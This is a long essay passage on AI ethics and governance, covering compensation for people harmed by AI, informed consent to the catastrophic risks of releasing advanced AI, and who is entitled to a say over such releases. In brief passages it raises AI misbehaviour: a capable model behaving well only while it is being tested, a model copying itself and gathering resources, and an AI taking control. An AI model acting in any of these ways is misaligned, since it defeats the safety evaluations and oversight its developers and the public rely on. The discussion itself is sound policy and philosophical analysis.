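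The most widespread cost of AI may be higher phone prices. AI data centres have made memory chips scarce, and the market researcher IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29%, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026). IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones costing under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Most people who buy those phones are poor, and for many of them a phone is the only way to get online.

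Under most theories of rights, a higher price wrongs nobody, because a manufacturer may sell its chips to whoever pays most. To a utilitarian, the chipmaker's gain offsets part of the buyer's loss. A prioritarian will mind more, because the money moves from some of the world's poorest consumers to some of its most profitable companies.

### Why passing the compensation test pays nobody

The compensation test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, and the gains from AI are spread among people who have no obligation to do so. When AI makes software cheaper to write, one company earns a higher profit, another's customers pay less and an experienced programmer gets a rise. None of them is likely to know which graduate would otherwise have had a job. The graduate may not know either, because employers that stop hiring don't tell the people they would have hired.

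Hicks argued in 1941 that if a society always chose the more productive arrangement, different people would lose each time, and almost everyone would be better off after long enough. This is plausible when losses are small and fall more or less at random. But the handloom weavers waited for the gains for most of their working lives, and many people who lose from AI may lose repeatedly, for example because they are poor, live near cheap land or graduated in a bad decade for finding work.

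A government can instead promise compensation. The United States did this in 1962, when Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance to help workers who lost their jobs because of imports. The programme eventually offered retraining, longer unemployment pay and help with moving. Workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job could receive part of the difference in wages.

The programme helped many of the people it reached. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) uses the fact that some government investigators approved more applications than others, and that workers were assigned to them largely by chance. Workers who were approved because they got a more lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, though by the end they no longer earned more each year. An official evaluation by Mathematica in 2012 found that participants earned less over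 four years than similar workers outside the programme. Hyman's method is better at separating the programme's effect from existing differences between participants and other workers.

Trade Adjustment Assistance reached few of the people who lost from trade. The government approved no applications from workers until 1969, and for decades the programme excluded most people in service jobs. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared parts of the United States that faced more competition from Chinese goods with parts that faced less. For every $1,000 of extra imports per worker, household earnings fell by about $549 a year per adult, while government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 per person. Very little of the $58 came from Trade Adjustment Assistance. Congress let the programme's authority lapse in July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped accepting new groups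 of workers.

The record suggests that compensation is possible but that a promise of it gives workers little security. The trade continued by default, but Congress had to keep renewing the assistance. Workers also had to show that imports had contributed to their dismissal, which was hard. A similar programme for AI would have the additional problem that a 23-year-old whom nobody hired has no dismissal to attribute to AI.

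### Proposals for sharing the gains

Several leaders of AI companies have proposed ways to share the gains. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested taxing large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year and distributing the proceeds to every adult citizen. Companies would pay the tax in shares, so citizens would become part-owners. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that the government take perhaps 3% of the revenue each time someone uses an AI model and redistribute it.

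Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. In *The Windfall Clause*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away a share of any profits large enough to be a noticeable part of the world economy. A company might agree to this more readily while such profits are still unlikely. The money could go to people a national dividend would not reach, such as call-centre workers in Manila. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that the transition to AI must be fair to historically disadvantaged groups, and worry that talk of extinction distracts from this.

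Most of these schemes would share the gains without compensating the losers. Suppose the government in the example of a million people takes 500,000 units from the winners. If it gives the units to the 1,000 losers, each is repaid in full. If it divides them equally among everybody, each person gets half a unit, and the losers are still 499.5 units worse off. A universal dividend is much simpler, because nobody has to prove that AI harmed them, but it has to be very large to make up for losing a career.

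Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, thinks cash is the wrong priority. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, because workers can demand better pay and conditions when jobs are plentiful. Acemoglu and Johnson would intervene earlier, by encouraging AI that gives people new tasks instead of replacing them. Fewer people would then lose out, but this approach depends on someone being able to tell in advance which kind of AI a company is building.

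Congress has enacted none of these national plans, and the measures governments have enacted are narrower. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, which shows that such a system can last, but the payment was only $1,000 in 2025. A federal law of July 2025 gives each American child born from 2025 to 2028 $1,000 in a stock-market account, but this doesn't help anyone now looking for a first job. Oregon passed a law in 2025 to make data centres pay for the electricity costs they cause, and regulators in Ohio required new data centres to pay for most of the power they reserve even if they don't use it. These two rules are modest, but they have an advantage over a dividend because they prevent some of the losses.

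Private sharing went further in one case, when OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and its charitable foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation's board decides how to spend the money, and people who lose work to AI have no claim on it.

### Losses that money cannot repair

A fund financed by AI, however generous, could do nothing for people whom AI had killed. Payments to their families could make up only for the families' own loss.

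Loss of standing is harder to judge. The historian E. P. Thompson, whose work Acemoglu and Johnson discuss, described how handloom weavers had worked at home with their families, at hours they chose. In a factory, they would become "hands" under someone else's orders. Many weavers stayed at their looms even after factory workers earned more, and some historians infer that they valued their independence above the extra pay. This is weak evidence, because the factories had few jobs for them. Still, a skilled person who receives a full replacement income could easily miss being needed. Sperling's public jobs might meet that need better than a dividend would, provided that the work was worth doing.

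Losing political power is different from other losses because people need that power to obtain compensation for the rest. British workers won better terms when employers needed their labour and politicians increasingly needed their votes. Ricardo wrote in 1821 that if machinery could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour. Strikes would then threaten nobody, and workers would depend on whoever controlled the machines or the government. Alaska's constitution protects its oil fund, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that legislators decide each year how large a dividend to pay. Alaskans who think the payment is too small can vote for other legislators, but people who had lost their political power along with their jobs would not have that option.

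## Whether people must consent to risks taken for the benefit of all

People who die can't be compensated afterward, so when progress puts lives at risk, it matters whether people agreed to the risk beforehand. Medical researchers have the most experience with this question. They have to test new treatments on people, and trials sometimes harm participants, while most of the benefit goes to later patients.

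### Nuremberg and Tuskegee

During the Second World War, German doctors experimented on concentration camp prisoners by freezing them, depriving them of oxygen and infecting them with typhus, often to learn how to keep German airmen and soldiers alive. In 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted 16 of the 23 defendants and sentenced seven to death. Its judgment included ten rules for experiments, now known as the Nuremberg Code, which begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential."

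Many American doctors thought such a code was for criminals and had little to do with them. Yet from 1932 the US Public Health Service had been observing about 400 black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease developed. Researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin from them even after it became the standard cure. The study ended only in 1972, after a former employee went to the press. It showed that doctors in a democracy could also sacrifice people to research, even without a war as an excuse.

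### Hans Jonas on progress as an optional goal

The philosopher Hans Jonas published *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* in 1969, three years before the Tuskegee study became public. He was a German Jew who had fled the Nazis, and his mother had died at Auschwitz. At a meeting recorded in the US President's Council on Bioethics' *Toward a "Richer Bioethics"* (2002), the council's chairman, Leon Kass, said Jonas was troubled most by the way an experiment can turn a person into a thing, a mere sample for others to act on. Kass contrasted this with the ordinary ways people use each other as means, such as hiring a plumber, and even with conscription, in which the soldier still acts.

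Jonas asks what could justify treating anyone this way, and distinguishes averting a disaster from promoting a good. A society facing invasion or plague may demand sacrifices that it can't demand for the sake of improvement. He thinks medical research is usually closer to improvement, because society survives steady death rates from cancer and heart disease, even though they are terrible for patients and their families.

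Jonas argues that people who benefit from past experiments owe gratitude to those who took part, but that society can't collect this debt by making them serve as subjects themselves. He treats the benefits as something like a gift, and compares progress to the appearance of a Newton or a St Francis, whose deeds nobody had a right to. He says that future people have a right to an unplundered planet but not to new miracle cures, so they have no claim to faster research either. He concludes that progress is "an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment", and that pursuing it ruthlessly could destroy moral values that society needs more than it needs quick cures.

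Jonas did not think asking for consent solved the problem. Patients depend on their doctors and want to please them, so even a polite request pressures them, and he called this semi-conscription. He wanted scientists to volunteer first, because they understand the research best and share its purpose. Others should follow in order of how well they understand it and how freely they can refuse, with the poor, the sick and prisoners last. Patients should take part only in research on their own disease. Gilbert Meilaender, another member of the council, observed that researchers usually recruit in almost the reverse order. Jonas knew his order would slow research and was willing to accept that.

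### Replies to Jonas

Some doctors at the time drew the opposite conclusion. Alex John London's book *For the Common Good* (2022) quotes the physician Walsh McDermott, who wrote in 1967 that when society's needs collide with an individual's rights, "someone has to play God". London argues that Jonas and McDermott both wrongly assumed that a real social need for research would override the subjects' rights, and that Jonas protected the subjects by denying that society had such a need.

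London thinks society does need research, because hospitals and governments rely on its findings to protect people's health and rights. But he argues that society must organise it as voluntary cooperation between free and equal people. Countries need blood donors, for example, and most meet that need without taking blood by force. This seems a better defence of consent than Jonas's, because it doesn't require people to believe that curing cancer is optional. It is less clear what London's view would require if too few people volunteered for research that could save many lives.

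Others defend a duty to take part in research. Chan and Harris argue in *Free riders and pious sons* that fairness obliges people to support the social institutions that sustain them, including research. On this view, someone who takes modern medicines but would never join a trial is a free rider. A critic can reply that people contribute to medicine in other ways, such as paying taxes or caring for relatives. Even if people have a moral duty to volunteer, it doesn't follow that others may enlist those who refuse.

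The geneticist Janet Rowley, who worked on leukaemia, told the President's Council that Jonas had overlooked desperate patients. When standard treatments fail, patients often ask for something new themselves, and today's successful treatments for childhood leukaemia depended on people like them. Another member pointed out that Jonas doesn't consider it an experiment on the patient to try a new therapy after the others have failed.

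But desperate people may misunderstand what they are agreeing to. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor on the council, cited a review that found early cancer trials directly benefited about 4 to 6% of participants. The benefit was a smaller tumour, which did not necessarily mean a longer life. Many participants nonetheless believed that the trial would help them.

Fethe, in *Beyond voluntary consent*, agrees with Jonas that people have no general duty to volunteer, but argues that preferring committed volunteers may make their consent less valid. One reason might be that commitment makes risks harder to judge. The surgeon William Halsted tested cocaine as an anaesthetic on himself and his colleagues. He became addicted for life and several of his friends died, although they all understood the research as well as anyone could.

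### The current rules and their exceptions

The Declaration of Helsinki is the World Medical Association's statement of principles for medical research. Its 2024 version states that the purposes of research "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants". *DoH2013 vs DoH2024* (Reiter, 2024) compares this version with the previous one, which already contained almost the same words. The 2024 version adds a paragraph stating that the principles still apply in public health emergencies, however urgently people need new treatments.

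The Declaration guides doctors and researchers, but the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), known as the Oviedo Convention, is a treaty that binds the governments that ratify it. Article 2 puts each person's interests and welfare above "the sole interest of society or science". The treaty requires doctors to get a patient's free and informed consent, which the patient can withdraw at any time. Twenty-nine states have ratified it, according to *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, a guide from the German bioethics centre DRZE. Germany has not, and some critics there think the treaty protects people too little because it allows limited research on those who can't consent.

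The word "sole" matters in Article 2. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) ranks the interests of society and science immediately after those of the individual, and gives the general interest priority in a few situations. The typical example is a government isolating someone with a serious infectious disease.

Compulsory vaccination is another example. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine on Henning Jacobson, who had refused a smallpox vaccine. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights let the Czech Republic fine parents and keep children out of nursery school over missing vaccinations. In both cases the penalties pressured people to agree, but officials did not vaccinate anyone by force.

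Quarantine stops a person from endangering others. Compulsory vaccination goes further, since it exposes healthy people to a small risk partly for other people's benefit, but it also protects them, and the vaccine has usually been through trials. An experiment exposes people to a risk to find something out. The Oviedo Convention allows governments to limit some rights of patients to protect public health, but not the protections for research subjects. In an epidemic, a government may therefore confine an infected man but may not test a new drug on him against his will. The drafters also decided not to let a country's economic well-being justify exceptions.

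These rules are stricter than Jonas's own view, because he would let society demand more from people during a widespread medical emergency. His exception is reasonable in principle, since refusing to help during a plague could lead to many deaths. But people who want to run an experiment are poor judges of whether there is an emergency; the German doctors, for example, thought the war justified their experiments.

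### The taxi at the bridge

A company that releases a powerful new AI system is in some ways experimenting on the public, because nobody knows everything the system will do. Jonas wanted researchers to volunteer for experiments before anyone else, but that doesn't help with the worst risks. A catastrophe would kill AI researchers along with everyone else, so they can't volunteer to take the risk alone.

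*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares the decision to release such a system to a choice in a taxi. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Any sensible passenger would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

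He then considers OpenAI's Sam Altman deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. He takes three differences from the taxi driver's case as reasons for more restraint. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but the decision puts eight billion lives at risk instead of four. Altman, unlike the taxi driver, does not ask for permission.

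OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on the paper, and no catastrophe followed. One release without disaster doesn't prove that such releases are safe, but a long series of them is some evidence that the risk from each was small. Häggström thinks earlier models caused no disaster mostly because they weren't capable enough. If so, their record is little evidence about the risk from much stronger systems.

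The taxi case leaves out people who need the technology urgently. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. Jumping might then be the best choice for him, as risky surgery is for the patient in Bostrom's comparison, and his relatives might well agree to it. But a stranger sharing the taxi could still object to being driven over the edge.

Scientists have made a comparable decision before. Ahead of the first nuclear test, in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely and went ahead without asking the public. In their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". Häggström notes a similar tone in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI, which didn't ask the public either, wrote that the model was probably not yet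 able to copy itself and gather resources, but that more research was necessary.

### How much risk is acceptable

People can't insist on zero risk. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He would ignore a probability of 10⁻³⁰ that an AI system will end civilisation.

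A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is harder to dismiss, because it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a great many for a single product. Häggström gives this number serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. One of Bostrom's estimates is that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, which would make the same risk an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future people but thinks the lives of everyone now alive are enough for the argument.

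He also discusses a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of AI that person's "Faust parameter". Aaronson puts his own at 2%, because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save people from them. This reasoning appeals to averting disaster, so it could fall under Jonas's exception, but only if there is good evidence that the other threats are close and that AI would help against them.

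In the legend, Faust stakes only his own soul. Someone with a parameter of 2% can't accept the risk for himself alone, because the same catastrophe would kill a neighbour whose parameter is zero. The parameter is useful for describing what risk a person would accept, but being willing to accept a risk doesn't give him the right to accept it on his neighbour's behalf.

Häggström adds a warning about repeated releases. If Altman accepts a 2% risk for GPT-5, he would presumably accept it again for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and his competitors could accept it for their systems. If the risks are independent, they add up as follows:

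| Risk of each release | Total after 10 releases | After 35 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.0035% | 0.01% |

If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, extinction would become more likely than survival after 35 releases. Even at 0.1% each, the total risk would pass 2% with the 21st release. Aaronson's 2% covers AI development as a whole, so this is no objection to his view, but a regulator who wanted to keep the total below 2% would have to set a much stricter limit for each system.

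The risks are probably not independent. If the danger depends mainly on whether current training methods are safe, surviving the early releases is evidence that later ones are safe too, and the total risk is lower than in the table. But each generation of models is more capable than the last, so the risk per release could rise.

Häggström doesn't state his own Faust parameter, but he puts it far below the current risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. Others think the risk is much smaller. Häggström argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before releasing a system, and that safety tests can't yet do this. One problem is that a model clever enough to be dangerous may also be clever enough to behave well during the tests.

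### A veto for everyone

If risking someone's life requires their informed consent, it seems that everyone should be able to refuse. Häggström takes up the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that giving everyone a veto would stop any project that affects many people, and with it the technological progress that has created so much wealth. But any weaker rule "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", so Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call it informed consent.

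If a project affecting the whole world needed everyone's consent and only one person in a million refused, it would face about 8,200 vetoes. Some people might refuse just to demand payment. More than a quarter of the world's people are children, and someone else would have to decide for them.

Informed consent works in medicine because a patient who declines a new cancer drug doesn't stop other patients from taking it. With a technology that could kill everyone, one person's refusal either has no effect or blocks the technology for the whole world.

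A narrower veto might avoid part of the dilemma. People could have a right to refuse serious risks to their lives, but no right to stop a railway because it would take away their customers. Most projects would then go ahead. But the veto would apply to an AI system only if its risk were large enough, and experts disagree about how large that risk is. One healthy person could also block the only technology with a chance of saving a stranger dying of cancer.

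### Consent by use and hypothetical consent

One alternative is to treat people who use AI as having agreed to it. John Locke argued similarly in 1689 that someone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep has agreed to obey its captain, though he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

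Hume's reply applies even more strongly to the claim that people consent to AI by using it. A person who stops using chatbots faces the same risk from a future system as someone who uses them all day. The Oviedo Convention allows research subjects to withdraw, but people can't leave a global experiment by closing an account. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters also hasn't agreed to superintelligence. Using a product may show that a person accepts its ordinary faults, such as wrong answers, if the company was honest about them.

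A second alternative is hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if asked under suitable conditions. *Why participating in (certain) scientific research is a moral duty* (2014) uses this idea to defend a duty to take part in some medical studies. Nobody knows what healthcare they will need, and good healthcare depends on continuing research, so self-interested people would agree to contribute to that research. The duty covers only studies with tiny risks and no real burdens, such as those that use stored tissue samples or medical records.

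The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments from hypothetical agreement on the grounds that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker form of a real one. Doctors do rely on something like hypothetical consent when they treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, and the Oviedo Convention allows this. But the treatment has to be for that patient's benefit, and doctors do this because they can't ask the patient, whereas most adults can answer a question about AI.

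It is also hard to know what people would agree to. If they didn't know their own age or health, those who cared only about life expectancy might accept a large risk of extinction for the chance of a very long life, while those who wanted above all to avoid the worst outcome would refuse. The answer depends on what is assumed about them, and people who disagree about AI will assume different things.

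Häggström also worries that enthusiasts might claim that people who reject the gamble are confused about what they really want, and then launch superintelligence in the name of those people's true preferences. He calls this paternalism. He doesn't object to all paternalism, but he objects to offering people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

### Consent through elections

In his 2025 paper, Häggström proposes collective consent through democratic elections in which campaigns centre on the risks of AI and voters are well informed about them. At the time he saw neither such campaigns nor well-informed voters. He thinks the companies would need this consent even if extinction were impossible, because their plans would disrupt the labour market and transform the rest of society.

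In a 2026 response to Bostrom's paper on when to launch superintelligence, Häggström says he thinks consent from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable condition for the most momentous action in history. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which "even I might say is a bit much".

The two proposals could give different results. The leading companies are American, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an American election could approve superintelligence while most of humanity opposed it. Even a global majority, however large, would not answer Hansson's point. If 60% of the world agreed, more than three billion people would still face a risk they had not accepted.

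A majority vote can provide authority but not, strictly speaking, consent. For example, an elected government can approve a nuclear power station over the objections of some of the people who live nearby. Those people never agreed to the risk, but they could campaign against it, sue, and vote for someone else next time. Democracies usually decide this way about risks that nobody can avoid individually, and "authority" seems a more honest description of what Häggström wants than "consent".

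Medical rules already combine individual consent with collective approval. The Oviedo Convention requires each research subject's consent and requires governments to hold appropriate public discussion of the fundamental questions that biology and medicine raise. Its Explanatory Report adds that the community must recognise and endorse choices about how to apply new developments. For example, patients in a country that has ratified the treaty can refuse to be experimented on even if parliament votes for the experiment, but they cannot veto public funding for genetics.

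Häggström's elections resemble the community's endorsement. Whether this is enough for AI depends on how a release affects people. The community can reasonably decide about an AI system that changes how offices work, as it does for other technologies. But if developers expose every person to a serious risk of death to find out whether a system is safe, that is closer to an experiment, and no majority could authorise it under the medical rules.

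An elected government's failure to act also does not count as approval. Parliament may have passed no law about superintelligence only because it has been slow. And elections protect people partly because voters can reverse a mistake, which they could not do after an AI had taken control.

Jonas went further in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), writing that the existence of humanity must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action". He thought people may gamble with their own lives, and a leader may gamble with a nation's future to avert a disaster, but nobody may gamble with humanity's existence for the sake of improvement. He also denied that humanity has a right to commit suicide, so even a unanimous vote would not permit the gamble. His rule can't be exactly right, because every action carries some tiny risk to humanity's existence, but it is more persuasive when the risk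 is a few per cent.

### Vagueness and the cost of delay

Opponents can object that society's consent is too vague to guide policy. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in", among other conditions. It didn't specify how many people would have to agree, in which countries, or to what question. A government would also need to know whether people had to approve each new system or only the first, and what would happen if they changed their minds. Without answers, officials could cite a favourable poll as consent or say that consent was missing, depending on their own view of AI.

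This is a good objection to relying on the phrase alone. But informed consent in medicine was also vague until governments and hospitals decided what patients must be told, who must approve a study and how people can withdraw. A legislature could do something similar for AI by setting a maximum risk, naming an independent body to assess the evidence and requiring a public vote before anyone builds a system above a certain level of capability.

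Precise procedures can still fail. The consent form at Rowley's hospital grew from one page to about five, and she thought patients would need a college education to understand it. The hospital had to train nurses to explain it. A referendum on a technical question about AI could have the same problem, and nobody could explain the question to each voter individually.

Opponents can also argue that waiting for consent causes deaths. None of the about 170,000 people who die each day agreed to a delay. The 8,000 expected deaths in Häggström's example are fewer than the number who die in an average 70 minutes. By the same arithmetic, a 1% risk of extinction equals 80 million expected deaths, or about 15 months of deaths at the current rate. If superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it more than 15 months to remove a 1% risk would lead to more deaths than it prevented.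 That assumption is extremely optimistic, and counting years of life, as Bostrom's model does, would give a different figure, but supporters of delay still have to account for the people who would die in the meantime.

However, the deaths come about differently. When a person dies of old age during a delay, nobody has exposed them to a new danger for other people's benefit. Jonas would say nobody had a right to the cure. A government that bans superintelligence still has to justify the ban to sick people who wanted someone to build it, but the danger to everyone else is a serious justification if it is real.

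A company may add that waiting achieves nothing if its rivals go ahead. Cassell (1978), in *The conflict between the desire to know and the need to care*, recalls a symposium about the moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Someone said that the research would have to start again, and Jonas asked, "why?" A scientist replied that if they didn't do it, someone else would, and Jonas again asked, "why?"

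Häggström suspects that similar reasoning helps to drive the AI companies. If a careful company really would replace a reckless one, its argument has some force. But people who have not consented to the reckless company's risks have not consented to the careful company's either, and the argument is also a reason for governments to stop both.

Dying patients have the strongest complaint about delay, and doctors can often respect their wishes. A woman with a year to live may be able to try an experimental drug at her own risk if a doctor is willing to help. She can't take the risk of superintelligence for herself alone, because an early launch would expose her grandchildren and everyone else to the same danger.

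## Who is entitled to a say over advanced AI

When a risk falls on everyone, individuals can't opt out of it, so somebody has to decide on behalf of people who disagree. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) discusses a similar case from a Neal Stephenson novel, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The weather improves in some countries and gets worse in others. Texas doesn't object, and the federal government pays little attention. Even if the federal government were well run and American voters supported the scheme, people abroad who faced worse storms would have no say in it.

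The leading American AI companies are in much the same position as the billionaire. People claim a say over what these companies do on four main grounds: that the decisions affect them, that they have to live under the rules, that they understand the technology, or that they own or built it.

### Four grounds for a say

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its best-known modern wording in 1970, thought it was probably the best general rule anyone would find for deciding whom to include. But he was uneasy about its implications. A friend from Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should get to take part in American elections because the results affected them so much.

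The philosopher Robert Goodin embraced this conclusion in 2007. He argued that the electorate can't consist of the people a decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who votes. If a country votes on building a nuclear power station near its border, its neighbours are in danger only if the plant is approved. Goodin therefore included anyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. He recognised that nobody could run the world this way. A worldwide vote looks absurd for most laws, but it seems much more natural for superintelligence, which could kill or enrich anyone alive.

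David Miller, an Oxford political theorist, denies that having a lot at stake entitles anyone to vote. In a paper collected in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022), he points out that job applicants care a lot about who gets the job, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. The committee owes them only fair consideration. This is a good objection to a general rule, but it is less convincing when a person's life is at stake, because no applicant is entitled to the job, whereas people are normally entitled not to have strangers endanger them.

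Under the rival all-subjected principle, everyone who has to obey a law should have a say in making it. The principle would include foreign residents, who usually can't vote in national elections, and leave out people abroad. It explains well why governments need elections, but an AI company can harm people without ruling them. For example, an American AI system could kill a farmer in Kenya, who would have no say under this principle because he doesn't have to obey American law.

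Companies also make rules, such as Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which influences the answers people get wherever they use Claude. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that such a document needs democratic authorisation, no matter how carefully the company wrote it or how openly it published it. The company could answer that users who dislike Claude can switch to another model, whereas citizens can't opt out of the criminal law. That answer works as long as there are real alternatives and any harm falls only on users.

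If expertise determined who had a say, researchers inside and outside the companies would have one and nearly everyone else would be left out. Researchers can judge better than the public whether a safety test is informative. But how much danger to accept in exchange for cures or wealth is not a technical question, and Estlund's "what makes you boss?" applies to AI researchers as much as to doctors. Also, if knowing more gave someone the right to rule, a superintelligence would have a better claim than any human. Anyone who rejects government by AI on principle must therefore deny that expertise alone can give a company authority.

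People can normally use what they own without asking others, so a programmer doesn't need the neighbours' permission to publish an app. But even Nozick, a strong defender of property rights, wrote that he may leave his knife where he likes, but not in your chest. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, asks readers to imagine that an entrepreneur had developed nuclear weapons first and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. Few people would think that inventing the weapons entitled him to decide how they were used.

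The argument from ownership can also be used against the companies. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: The Right to AI* that society produces the data AI systems learn from and should own and manage it collectively. A novelist whose books helped to train a model may well deserve payment, but giving her a vote on the model's release needs further justification, since a company that supplies steel to a carmaker doesn't get to decide where people drive.

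The table shows who would have a say over an American company's release of a superintelligent system on each ground.

| Person | Affected | Subject to American law | Expert | Owner or builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer at the company, living in San Francisco | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI researcher at a university in Paris | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Retired teacher in Ohio whose pension fund holds AI shares | Yes | Yes | No | Barely |
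| Farmer in Kenya | Yes | No | No | No |
| Seven-year-old in Ohio | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Someone born in 2100 | Disputed | Not yet | No | No |

American elections don't match any of the columns. The engineer pays taxes and obeys the law but can't vote in them, while an American citizen who has lived in Paris for thirty years can.

### Who decides who votes

A democracy can't hold its first vote until someone has settled who may take part. If that is settled by a vote, someone must first decide who may take part in that vote, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

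A vote could not settle whether Americans alone or all of humanity should decide about superintelligence, because the result would probably depend on who voted and could not show that the right people had. Americans voting alone would probably keep the decision for themselves. If everyone voted, foreigners would outnumber Americans by about 24 to 1 and would probably claim a share.

Miller prefers democratic units whose members are likely to treat each other as political equals and feel some solidarity, which will often mean existing states. He disagrees both with theorists who conclude that all boundaries are arbitrary and that we may as well keep the existing ones, and with those who conclude that people excluded by a boundary should always be free to challenge it. He notes that redrawing boundaries has sometimes helped democracy, for example by separating populations that found it hard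 to live together as one people, but that a democracy also needs a fairly stable membership to make coherent decisions.

He also distinguishes who takes part in a decision, where it applies, and which issues it covers. Oxford's city council decides about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services, and few people consider this undemocratic. For AI, this distinction allows a more modest solution than a world electorate. American voters could decide whether AI may teach in American schools or replace American civil servants, while an international body decided about systems that could kill people elsewhere.

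Letting people who already have a say decide who else gets one has a poor record. Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, a radical newspaper predicted that people who gained the vote would help others gain it too. Goodin recounts that the middle classes lost their enthusiasm for reform once they had the vote.

### Votes weighted by stake

Decisions rarely affect people equally, so giving every affected person an equal vote may seem unfair. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) argues that under the all-affected principle, the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects their interests.

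In the example of a million people, 999,000 would gain 1 unit of welfare from a technology and 1,000 would lose 500 units each. There might also be 100,000 future people who would each miss a life worth 50 units. If everyone votes in their own interest, and representatives vote for the future people, the results are:

| Electorate and weights | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people, one vote each | 999,000 | 1,000 | Passes |
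| Living people, weighted by stake | 999,000 | 500,000 | Passes |
| Living and future people, one vote each | 999,000 | 101,000 | Passes |
| Living and future people, weighted by stake | 999,000 | 5,500,000 | Fails |

If votes are weighted by stake, the 1,000 losers still lose, but by two to one instead of 999 to one. When people vote in their own interest, a vote weighted this way always gives the same answer as adding up everyone's welfare. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius reaches a similar result in Bowman's collection. He imagines "guardian angels" who vote on behalf of future people, and finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism. Someone who favors voting as a way to avoid utilitarian conclusions should therefore be wary of weighting the votes.

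Weighting votes by stake would also be difficult in practice, because somebody would have to measure each person's stake and people would have every reason to exaggerate. Dahl asked whether those who pay more tax should get more votes because tax decisions affect them more. An AI billionaire could make the same argument about a vote on AI. A defender of weighting can answer that an extra million dollars matters much less to a billionaire than a job does to a clerk, but tax officials who record people's income have no way to record how much it matters to them.

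### Foreigners, children and future people

The case for including foreigners is simplest when a decision puts them in the greatest danger. Anna Stilz, a political theorist whose criticisms Fung and Gray summarise, worries that giving outsiders influence can stop a group of people from governing themselves by their own values. This is a serious objection to letting foreigners vote on American schools, but it is much weaker when Americans are deciding whether to take a risk that could kill people in other countries.

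Children have more years to lose than anyone else, but most of them can't judge the question, so adults have to speak for them. Parents do this imperfectly, since a parent with a fatal disease may want superintelligence sooner than would be best for the child. Another option is to give older people's votes less weight. Axel Gosseries examines that idea in Bowman's collection and finds that the main arguments for it have some initial appeal but face serious and perhaps insurmountable objections. On AI, it is also unclear whether older or younger people's votes should count for more, because old people gain the most from haste on Bostrom's model, but children lose the most if haste proves fatal.

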